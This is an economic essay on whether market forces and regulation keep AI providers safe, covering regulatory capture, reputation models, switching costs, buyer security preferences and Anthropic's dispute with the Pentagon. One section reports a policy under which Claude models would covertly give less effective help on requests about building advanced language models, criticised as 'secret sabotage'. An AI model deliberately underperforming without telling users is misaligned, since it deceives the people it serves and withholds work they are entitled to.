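US Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whom the regulation would benefit. The investor Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, goes further, describing much of the talk about AI safety as attempted regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge against Dario Amodei, who warned in June 2026 that the most powerful AI systems might come to resemble nuclear materials and called for more regulation.

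A safety floor can favor large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in AI sales and half of revenue for a startup with $10 million. A company that already spends heavily on safety also has less to lose from a high floor than its rivals do. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed versions of a Massachusetts safety bill, and that Anthropic's version went further. Regulatory capture would explain these endorsements, but so would sincere worry about the risks.

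Driving out smaller developers could make AI less safe as well as more expensive. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure, whereas many teams can examine an open-weight model for flaws.

One option is to exempt small companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. SB 53 partly does this through its revenue threshold. But a small company can then undercut the large ones, and might release a dangerous model before it grows big enough for the law to apply.

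Harrison's argument also relies heavily on motives, explaining each company's position on safety by how it makes money. He puts Microsoft among the supporters of closed models because it sells the computing power they run on. Yet Microsoft later defended open-weight models, even though Transformer reports that most of its AI revenue apparently comes from OpenAI. Companies that oppose regulation have financial motives too. Harrison attributes Meta's support for open models to its interest in improving its own products. And as the two-provider example showed, a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public. Whether a new competitor could meet the rule at a reasonable cost is a more useful question than who profits from it.

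The secrecy of the US AI review framework is a serious problem because newcomers can't meet rules they haven't read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies have seen the framework and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The government could fix this without lowering any standard. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts that there may be good reasons to keep the test secret, but sees none for hiding how the program works.

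### Safety as a cover for slowing rivals

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its new Claude models would detect requests related to developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations (Willison, 2026). Anthropic was worried about AI systems that improve themselves, but the people affected could include its competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic soon apologized and said it would make the limits visible, though the programmer Willison would have preferred it to drop them.

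This is good evidence that a company can use safety to justify a policy that also hurts its rivals. But Anthropic wrote this policy itself, and no common safety floor required it. The episode arguably strengthens the case for public rules, which could define acceptable restrictions and require companies to disclose them.

Ball also argued that month, in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, which Willison quotes, that a leading model has only a few months after release before competitors catch up and "margins compress". Each week of delay shortens the time a company has to recover its costs. Ball adds that companies are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion to serve 100 government-approved customers.

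The objection about approved customers applies only to rules that restrict sales, which a safety floor needn't do. The objection about delay depends on which models the rule covers. Suppose a new model earns an extra $5 million a day for 120 days, until rivals match it. If a review delays only this model by 30 days, the company has 90 days left and loses $150 million. If the review also delays its rivals by 30 days, the company still gets its 120 days, starting a month later, and loses only the cost of waiting, such as interest and idle computers. If the US framework exempts open-weight models, as reported, and they are the first to catch up, a closed provider that waits for a review loses the full $150 million.

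By July, Ball was working for OpenAI and had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in more advanced ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this. But even if Ball is right, a slowdown isn't necessarily bad for safety. In Gan's model, labs slow down to a much safer pace when they can't keep their advances to themselves.

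## How easily customers switch and how much margin is left

Even if no law holds a provider to a safety standard, it may keep its promises to avoid losing future sales. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains when that threat is strong enough. It depends on how many customers would leave a seller that cheats and how much profit the seller would lose with them, and commoditization affects both.

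### What it takes to keep a promise

Klein and Leffler imagine a market where no court enforces promises about quality and no manager values honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't judge quality before they pay, except to rule out the very worst products. But they talk to each other, so if a seller cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and never again pay that seller for quality.

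The threat of losing customers doesn't keep sellers honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production. A seller that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave, so it cheats. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for quality. Sellers keep their word only if the price is far enough above cost that their future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money".

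Suppose a safe AI service costs 10 per unit to supply and an unsafe one costs 6. Customers find out about cheating after one period, interest is 10% per period, and some customers are so locked in that they stay anyway. The provider does at least as well by staying safe if

$$(p-h)\,\frac{1+r}{r} \;\ge\; (p-l)\left(1+\frac{s}{r}\right)$$

*p* is the price, *h* is the cost of safe service, *l* is the cost of unsafe service, *r* is the interest rate per period, and *s* is the share of customers who stay after they find out the service was unsafe. The left side is today's value of earning the safe margin in every period. The right side is today's value of earning the larger, unsafe margin from everyone for one period and then only from those who stay.

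The formula adds the locked-in share *s* to Klein and Leffler's model, in which every customer leaves a firm that cheats. It also assumes that the provider sells the same amount whether or not it cheats, whereas in their model a cheating firm expands its output.

To keep the service safe, the price must be at least 10.4 if every customer leaves, and at least 14.8 if half are locked in and stay, because the provider can keep cheating them. The following table gives the minimum price for the costs above and for an unsafe service that costs 9.5, which makes safety 5% of the cost instead of 40%.

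| Share of customers who stay | Unsafe service costs 6 | Unsafe service costs 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.40 | 10.05 |
| 10% | 10.89 | 10.11 |
| 25% | 11.87 | 10.23 |
| 50% | 14.80 | 10.60 |
| 75% | 23.60 | 11.70 |

When safeguards are cheap, a small price premium is enough to keep a provider from skipping them, even if many customers can't easily switch. But if no customers would leave over skipped safeguards, no price is high enough, because the provider earns more by skipping them in every period. Safety for third parties often comes close to this case, since few customers may leave over harm to strangers.

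The premium also has to rise if customers are slow to learn about cheating. Klein and Leffler note that learning is slow when buyers communicate imperfectly, forget, or include newcomers who never heard about the cheating. In the example with no locked-in customers, if cheating goes unnoticed for five periods instead of one, the lowest price that deters it rises from 10.4 to about 12.4. Better testing lowers the premium. If buyers could spot any service that costs less than 8 to supply, a provider could save at most 2 by cheating, and a price of 10.2 would be enough.

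So easy switching lowers the premium a provider needs, while interchangeability lowers the premium it can get.

Customers who can leave easily also leave for reasons other than safety. Suppose half of an honest provider's customers left every period for a newer model and nobody replaced them. Its future profits would shrink so quickly that the lowest price would be 14.8 again, even with no one locked in. Easy switching helps most when customers use it to punish failures, and a good reputation is worth less if they mostly use it to chase small improvements in capability.

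### What falling prices do to the premium

The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports this estimate from Epoch AI, which looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

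The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new. The cost falls by 66% a quarter at first, and by 32% a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, a job that cost $1 with a new model would cost about 12 cents six months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly be able to charge a premium for a new level of performance, before competition and better technology bring the price down. If that is right, the AI market offers the kind of premium that Klein and Leffler's argument requires, but a company has to keep earning it by reaching new levels of performance.

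A falling price doesn't necessarily shrink the margin, though. If the price, the cost of safe service and the cost of unsafe service all fall 13-fold, the condition above is as easy to meet as before. It gets harder to meet if the price falls faster than costs do, or if safety doesn't get cheaper too. A filter that runs on the same chips as the model probably will get cheaper. Salaries for the people who test models for dangerous abilities won't fall, but growing sales spread them over more customers.

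In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) uses the same research to argue that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear. Leading developers keep improving their best models while also making any given level of performance cheaper to run. An open-weight rival that matches last year's closed model has to compete with this year's cheap closed model, which may be just as good.

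The prices customers actually pay are falling too. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses data from Ramp, an expense management company where he is lead economist. The average price per million tokens fell 21% in the latest month, and businesses' token use grew faster than their spending. Such an average can fall because providers cut prices or because customers move to cheaper models, but at least some of this drop came from price cuts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) by SaaStr, which covers the software business and also runs a venture fund.

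### What the accounts show

Anthropic's filings for its public share sale give the best view of the margin left after these cuts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, but the adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and charges for a program that matches employees' donations. With those included, a profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third.

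Nolan attributes the lower margin mostly to computing power that Anthropic bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Competition may also have contributed. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If Anthropic had collected that money with no change in its sales or costs, the adjusted margin would have been about 18%. This calculation is too simple, because lower prices attract more use and newer models may be cheaper to run, but it suggests that the price cuts weren't trivial.

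OpenAI's accounts look much worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. These figures come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, not from a public filing.

None of this directly measures the margin on one more token. A company's total costs include training the next model and paying researchers, so it can make a large overall loss while earning a good margin on every request. A careless provider would lose its customers and, with them, many years of that per-request margin. Margin percentages are also hard to compare between companies, because companies can record revenue differently. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies' marketplaces as revenue. If a customer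 pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost. A company that recorded only the $80 would make the same profit but report a higher margin.

Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers may matter as much as its margin. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that its commitments total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Its customers have not committed to matching purchases, and Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's commitments could squeeze margins if demand slows.

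For Klein and Leffler, costs that a firm can't recover work like collateral. In the earlier example, where safe service costs 10, suppose 4 of that pays for computers the provider must keep paying for even if nobody uses them. At a price of 10 the provider makes no profit, but if its customers leave it saves only 6, so it loses 4 per unit in every later period. Over two periods, that loss is more than the 4 it could gain by cheating. A provider with very high fixed costs may therefore guard its reputation carefully even when its margin is thin.

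However, this only works if the provider can't resell the computing power, and it probably could while chips are scarce. The $5 billion of short-term computing that Anthropic bought in the third quarter is also weak collateral, since the company can let those contracts lapse. And a provider close to bankruptcy might stop caring about future sales. Klein and Leffler show that no premium keeps a seller honest in a period that everyone knows is its last.

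Fast growth strengthens the incentive to stay trustworthy. Klein and Leffler find that a firm which expects its sales to grow needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to lose. In the original example, if sales grew 5% a period, the lowest price would fall from 10.4 to about 10.2. Anthropic's revenue was more than 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so even a modest margin per token could add up to a large reward for staying trustworthy. The slowdown in its growth weakens this incentive.

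### Whether customers actually move

A business can credibly threaten to leave a provider only if it has an alternative, and many already pay more than one. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in Kharazian's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of those that paid for AI. The share is higher if some businesses paid only other providers.

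Ramp's data are a weak test of how easily customers switch. Any payment for AI during the month counts as adoption, so one employee's subscription counts as much as a product with a million users (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). A customer's engineers might use one company's model and its legal department another's, with neither model able to replace the other. Startups and technology firms are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and they probably find switching easier than most firms do.

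Research on whether customers use one model or several is a little contradictory. Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They found that more firms were using several models over time, but that most still concentrated on one. They think this looks more like experimentation than lasting reliance on several suppliers. A firm that has recently tried a rival's model can leave more quickly if something goes wrong, even if it sends the rival very little work.

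Price seems to influence customers less than it would if AI models were commodities, as the mid-2025 figures from OpenRouter suggested. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models kept most of the traffic even though open models of the same measured intelligence cost 90% less. They also estimated, preliminarily, that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run, which leaves revenue about the same. If buyers thought rival models were identical, a provider that undercut the others by 10% would gain far more business than that. But short-run estimates miss customers who need several months to test a replacement.

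OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter's data cover just under 1% of paid language model use. But its customers can swap models easily, which makes their limited response to price more striking.

Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. These firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm, so they have a strong reason to shop around.

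If two firms with 100 employees each, one at each spending level, could cut their bills by 10% by switching, the heavy spender would save $102,000 a month and the median firm $163. Even if switching cost the heavy spender $150,000, it would recover that in about six weeks. If the median firm had built a chatbot like the shop's and switching cost $15,000, it would take more than seven years to recover the cost. So most customers may be nearly locked in while most of the revenue isn't, which means the locked-in share in the formula should be a share of revenue rather than of customers.

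Unlike thousands of small customers, a few large ones can also ask for a security audit, test a model for months before they commit, or demand contractual penalties for a leak.

Market shares have moved quickly. In Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, Anthropic's share of what companies spend on AI models through APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has a stake in these results. SaaStr reports that Anthropic also led in Ramp's data, with 60.5% of token spending by businesses on Ramp in one week of October.

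But a provider's share can change without any customer switching. Menlo estimates that companies' total spending on using AI grew more than fivefold over the same year. If API spending grew as fast, Google's 9% would be worth more than twice as much as its 21% the year before. Google could have kept every customer and still lost more than half of its share because new spending went elsewhere. For a provider worried about its reputation, losing future customers may hurt as much as losing current ones, so fast growth could give it a reason to behave well even if no current customers switched.

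Anthropic's own measure of customer loyalty, net revenue retention, also doesn't show how many customers would leave after a serious failure. It compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. Rijo reports a figure of about 900%, which means existing customers are spending much more in total, but many could still have left. Suppose ten customers each paid $1 last year. If five have left and the other five now pay $18 each, the group's total has gone from $10 to $90, which is 900%.

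Newcomers can gain customers fast too. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%. Kharazian expects a three-way race that will put more pressure on prices. Entry like this reduces the premium every company can charge, whatever the newcomer's approach to safety.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Conner describes. Customers had no access from June 12 until July 1, so anyone who relied on those models had to use an older Anthropic model, switch to a rival or wait.

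This is closer to a natural experiment than most evidence on switching, because the models disappeared after a government decision, not because customers tired of them or a competitor released something better. It also resembles a provider holding back a model for safety testing, where the cost depends on how many customers come back.

Anthropic's total sales kept growing through the gap. SaaStr gives its annualized revenue as $47 billion in May and $65 billion at the end of July, a 38% increase. Anthropic may still have lost customers if new spending offset the loss, and sales might have grown faster without the withdrawal.

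Some later figures look better for OpenAI. In *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, Kitson (2026) reported in August that Ramp's data showed US companies shifting toward OpenAI. In September, the share of Ramp's businesses that paid OpenAI rose by 1.1 percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for Anthropic. The withdrawal may have contributed to this, but OpenAI could also have gained from its new models or lower prices.

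Monthly totals can't show how easily customers switch, because a business that fell back on an older Claude model still paid Anthropic and would look loyal. Measuring this would require tracking the businesses that used the two models before June 12, recording where each sent its requests during the gap, and counting how many returned. Providers' logs contain some of this information, and a routing service such as OpenRouter could track customers as they move from one company's models to another's.

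Even that would only show how customers react when a model becomes unavailable. They couldn't keep using the two models, so we can't tell from the episode how many would have chosen to leave after a data leak, when staying would have been easier.

### The case that models are not commodities

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, argues that customers are more tied to their provider than benchmark scores suggest. It estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that switching costs last longer. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which companies have built into their automated systems for testing and releasing software and into their procedures for complying with regulations. A company that switched providers would have to change those systems and procedures as well as the model.

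The spread of agents could strengthen this argument. Menlo reports that agents account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, because one request from a person can set off dozens of steps. Small differences between models compound over many steps. If a job takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the job 82% of the time. At 98% per step, the completion rate falls to 67%. Two models that seem equally good in conversation may therefore perform very differently as agents, and a customer has to test whole jobs before it can trust a replacement.

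Choi and colleagues pointed out that what an agent has learned about a customer is another switching cost. But OpenRouter's customers run agents on a service that lets them change models easily, so an agent doesn't automatically lock anyone in. Lock-in depends on who keeps the agent's memory and its connections to other software. If the shop stores its bot's records on its own systems, it can hand them to the next provider. Revolut dropped Claude for local models, so integration with a coding agent isn't permanent either.

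Customers pay for the newest models even when cheaper ones are available, which is the better evidence against commoditization. In Kharazian's data, the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of AI model spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before. Menlo found that open models accounted for 19% of companies' usage but only 4% of the spending. Taken at face value, these figures mean customers paid five to six times as much per unit of usage for closed models. The comparison probably overstates the gap, since a company that runs an open model on its own hardware pays for chips and electricity rather than tokens, and those costs may not appear in the 4%.

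Demirer and colleagues describe two kinds of difference between models that could support such a premium even if customers aren't locked in. Some models are more capable than others, and buyers vary widely in how much capability they need. Models also differ in which jobs they suit, so no single model is best for every use.

But the premium doesn't last long. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. Customers can evidently move to a new model within a few months, at least when the same company sells it, though they may still be attached to the provider. Demirer and colleagues also find that the leading models and the companies behind them change often.

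Anthropic doesn't seem to think switching costs will protect it for long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But a company whose customers couldn't leave would have less reason to worry about a rival's better model.

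AI is also more of a commodity for some jobs than for others. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, and he considers it a good candidate for cheaper and faster models. A better model can save an engineer hours, but a customer asking where a parcel is may not notice the difference. The shop's provider therefore probably earns a smaller premium than a provider of coding agents. But if the shop uses the same bot to handle refunds, a mistake can be as serious as a bug in code.

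In Klein and Leffler's model, it doesn't matter where the premium comes from. A customer who pays extra for capability takes that money away when it leaves over a data leak, so a lead in capability can give a company a reason to be careful. But a large lead also makes customers reluctant to go. Take three providers with the original costs of 10 and 6:

| Provider's position | Price it can charge | Share who stay after a failure | Lowest price that keeps it safe |
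|---|---|---|---|
| Same as its rivals | 10.2 | 0% | 10.4 |
| Slightly better | 12 | 20% | 11.5 |
| Far better | 15 | 60% | 17 |

Only the second provider stays safe. The first earns too little to care about losing customers, and the third knows that most of its customers will tolerate a failure. The cheaper safeguards from the earlier table, which cost 0.5 per unit instead of 4, would keep all three safe. Those numbers are based on the assumption that at least 40% of customers notice a failure and care enough to leave.

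## Whether buyers notice safety and pay for it

A provider has a commercial reason to protect its reputation only if buyers notice its failures and care enough to leave. How much they notice depends on the kind of failure. A shop whose chatbot leaks customers' addresses will usually hear complaints, and it can spot excessive refusals within a few days of trying a model. But it will probably never find out how reliably the same model refuses to help someone build a weapon.

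### What buyers say about security

Businesses tend to rank security near the top when asked what matters to them. In 2024, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed companies about why they moved to a new language model, and 46% named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities (quoted in Willison, 2024).

This is weak evidence that safety sells. The four shares add up to 173%, so companies could evidently give more than one reason, and the two-point lead over price may be noise. The category also combines managers who fear a leak of customer records with those who worry about biological weapons, and the first group is surely larger. Menlo's stake in Anthropic, which promotes itself as the careful AI company, is another reason for caution. The same passage also links some companies' switch from OpenAI to Anthropic with capability, because Claude 3.5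 Sonnet had become the best model available.

*Harnessing Enterprise Value* (Fu, McIlwain and Ramaswami, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 150 senior decision-makers at large companies. Its three authors work for Madrona, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Security, privacy and compliance together were the top criterion for buying an AI product. When a trial didn't lead to a full contract, 31% of respondents ranked these requirements as the main reason, nearly twice the share for any other reason. Some 52% put them among their top three reasons, compared with 30% for price and 27% for a product that didn't work as promised.

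Buyers also worry about mistakes. S&P Global (2025) found that 29% of organizations considered doubts about accuracy a significant obstacle to investing in generative AI, as many as cited budget limits.

Security may matter more to buyers as models become more alike, but so may price. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews and a survey for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that both had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. One executive said all the models were now good enough for most tasks, so price had become much more important.

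None of this shows that buyers will pay extra for a more secure product, because a company may treat security as a test that suppliers either pass or fail. Suppose a company allows at most three leaks per 100,000 conversations, and three providers have rates of five, two and one. The company rules out the provider with five and can choose between the other two on price. The provider with one leak then earns nothing extra for having half as many as its rival, so providers have a strong reason to meet the limit but no reason to improve further.

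Researchers could measure how much shops would pay for safety, which the rankings leave out, by offering them two models that differ only in price and leak rate. They could then raise the price of the safer model until only half of the shops still chose it. If that happened at an extra 0.3 cents per conversation, a typical shop with 100,000 conversations a month would pay $300 a month for the difference. The shops should have to spend real money, because in a survey they could say security comes first without paying for it.

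### What they do when they choose

Buyers' security concerns don't always outweigh a low price. In July 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) listed companies' reluctance to use Chinese developers' APIs among the reasons open-source models weren't gaining ground. A year later, Chinese models handled a record 58% of the tokens that American firms processed through OpenRouter, according to Fortune (2026), which attributed the models' rise to price and performance.

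These firms may still care about their data, since an American hosting company can run a Chinese open-weight model without sending anything to China. OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market, and measuring share by tokens gives a lot of weight to cheap, high-volume jobs. But the figures suggest that worries about where a model comes from are weaker than they sound, at least among customers who can switch easily.

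Concern about data security can also lead buyers to opposite choices. In the 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues found that larger companies used open-source models more than smaller ones did, partly because they could run the models and keep their data on their own premises. But *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 large companies for the same firm in which more than a third preferred closed models. The researchers were surprised that data security was one of the reasons.

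They also found that about 80% of companies were comfortable getting models directly from AI developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. Once customers trust all the leading developers with their data, that trust gives no developer much of an advantage, although a developer that lost it could still suffer badly.

Buyers seem to review their suppliers far more often than they leave them. In the survey by Fu and colleagues, 77% of companies re-evaluated their AI tools at least every six months or on a rolling basis. But Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025 and found that only 11% had changed providers in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% hadn't changed models.

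If 46% of those who changed providers did so partly for safety, as in Menlo's 2024 survey, then about 5% of companies switched partly for safety in a year. This estimate is crude because it combines two different samples, and some of the moves in the 2024 survey may have been upgrades within the same provider. Still, that 5% could worry a provider if it included a few of its largest customers.

### Did safety win customers for Anthropic?

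VentureBeat argues that safety made Claude popular with businesses, citing customers' accounts as part of its evidence. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company that gave Claude to 2,500 developers, told VentureBeat that Anthropic prioritized safety and security "a lot more" than other AI developers. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, found that Claude stood out for avoiding distracting, unsafe or deceptive behavior.

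These customers may well be sincere, but they had other reasons to be pleased. Palo Alto Networks, for example, also developed features 20% to 30% faster after it chose Claude. Companies that publicly recommend a supplier are usually happy with it overall, so their testimonials can't show which quality persuaded them to buy.

VentureBeat also cites Menlo's figures on Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in companies' spending, but Menlo explains that lead differently. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) attribute Anthropic's rise to programming, where they estimate it had 54% of the market and OpenAI 21%. They say Anthropic's models had led the coding leaderboards for almost all of the previous 18 months.

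The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz had a similar result. Executives who used Claude for software development and data analysis consistently credited rapid gains in capability. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and Menlo in Anthropic, so the two firms have opposite interests in how people see the competition between the labs, yet they explain Anthropic's gains in much the same way.

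Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI dominated customer support, while Anthropic led in the work its models were known to be best at. If safety had decided sales, Anthropic should have done especially well in customer support, where the public sees a bot's mistakes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because support bots were among the first uses companies adopted, when OpenAI had few serious rivals, and many companies never replaced a model that worked well enough.

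Safety research might also be part of the reason Claude is good at programming. VentureBeat argues that the same methods produce both safety and consistency, and a programmer would value an assistant that doesn't pretend its code works. If so, the market rewards safety research indirectly, but only the research that makes the product better for its buyer. That excludes work such as filters that block questions about nerve agents, since they don't improve a programmer's code.

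### What a buyer can check

A buyer can measure common failures fairly well. Suppose a shop runs 300 test conversations and sees no leaks. If the true leak rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be only 5%, so the shop can be reasonably confident that the rate is lower. But a rate just below 1% could still mean nearly 1,000 leaks a month in 100,000 conversations. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the shop would need about 300,000 tests without a leak.

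Comparing two providers takes more work. If one model leaks customers' details in one conversation per 1,000 and the other in two, the shop needs roughly 23,500 conversations with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is about a week of its real traffic per model, so the shop could learn from experience which one is safer, provided that someone or something catches the leaks. In the process, the two models would expose about 70 customers' details.

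Few companies do this much. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that buyers first narrowed their options using public rankings such as LM Arena, then ran their own trials and asked employees for feedback. LM Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A model that gives pleasant answers but is easy to hijack could do well in those rankings and in a short trial.

Developers publish the results of their own tests of a model's abilities and safety in reports called system cards. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's 153-page card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5 and suggests that the longer one makes it easier for companies to approve a purchase. However, length is a poor measure of safety, and the two cards aren't directly comparable because Anthropic reported how often attackers succeeded when allowed up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported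 single attempts.

The number of attempts can matter more than the difference between the models. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A buyer who compared that 87% with a 1% success rate from single attempts on another model would think the second model was far safer, even if the models were identical.

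Independent evaluators can solve this problem by running the same tests on every model. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted publicly known hijacking attacks is useful to a shop whose bot reads emails. But such results go out of date within months, as developers release new models and attackers find new methods.

Records of past incidents can also mislead buyers. Suppose a provider with 60% of the market has had 12 publicly known leaks, and a provider with 10% has had five. The larger provider looks worse, but has had only 0.2 leaks per percentage point of market share, compared with 0.5 for the smaller one. A provider that looks for failures and reports them will also appear less safe than one that keeps quiet. The EU and California now require some incident reports, but developers send these to regulators, so they don't automatically help a shop choose a model.

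### The Pentagon and "all lawful purposes"

Buyers notice restrictions on use more easily than leaks, especially when they want to do what the provider forbids. In early 2026, the US Defense Department insisted that AI companies let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic already supplied the department and had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, but it refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

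The department had alternatives. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported an official's claim that one of three other AI companies had accepted the department's terms and that the other two were being more flexible than Anthropic. Later in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The order canceled a $200 million contract, according to Minevich's *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (2026). BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic within hours of the Pentagon's decision, and that Google and xAI also moved to take on classified work.

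Anthropic's limits mainly protected third parties, such as people who might come under surveillance. They restricted the buyer, so the buyer turned to more permissive sellers, which is close to what pessimists about competition would predict. Anthropic responded that no punishment would change its position, which suggests it was willing to lose the business.

Installing a replacement takes longer than announcing one, though. A Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, reports that Microsoft told the court government suppliers would face significant costs to remove Anthropic's software, and that some might have no alternative because Anthropic's products were unique. Microsoft owns stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

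The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which an ordinary customer can't do. The government had previously reserved that label for foreign companies such as Huawei. Anthropic sued, and in August a district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. But in September, an appeals court upheld a related designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

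The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions, along with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable for military operations. VentureBeat credits Anthropic's safety work with making Claude more reliable. Both views make sense, because a model can be reliable for a business that wants consistent answers and unreliable for an army that might need an answer the model is restricted from giving.

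### How far the losses spread

Anthropic's executives described the damage in court filings in March. The figures in the following table come from *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

| Business affected | Amount | What the executives reported |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | Over $150 million a year | They expected to lose it immediately |
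| All public sector sales | Over $500 million a year | Could shrink substantially or disappear if defense contractors left |
| A Food and Drug Administration project | Over $100 million in anticipated sales | A partner had switched to a rival's model |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| One customer's contract | $15 million | Paused |
| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million | Cut to $5 million |

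Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic's executives were asking a judge for urgent help, so they had a reason to emphasize the damage, and the largest figures are forecasts. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, was more reassuring to customers, writing that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected because it covered only work done directly under the department's contracts.

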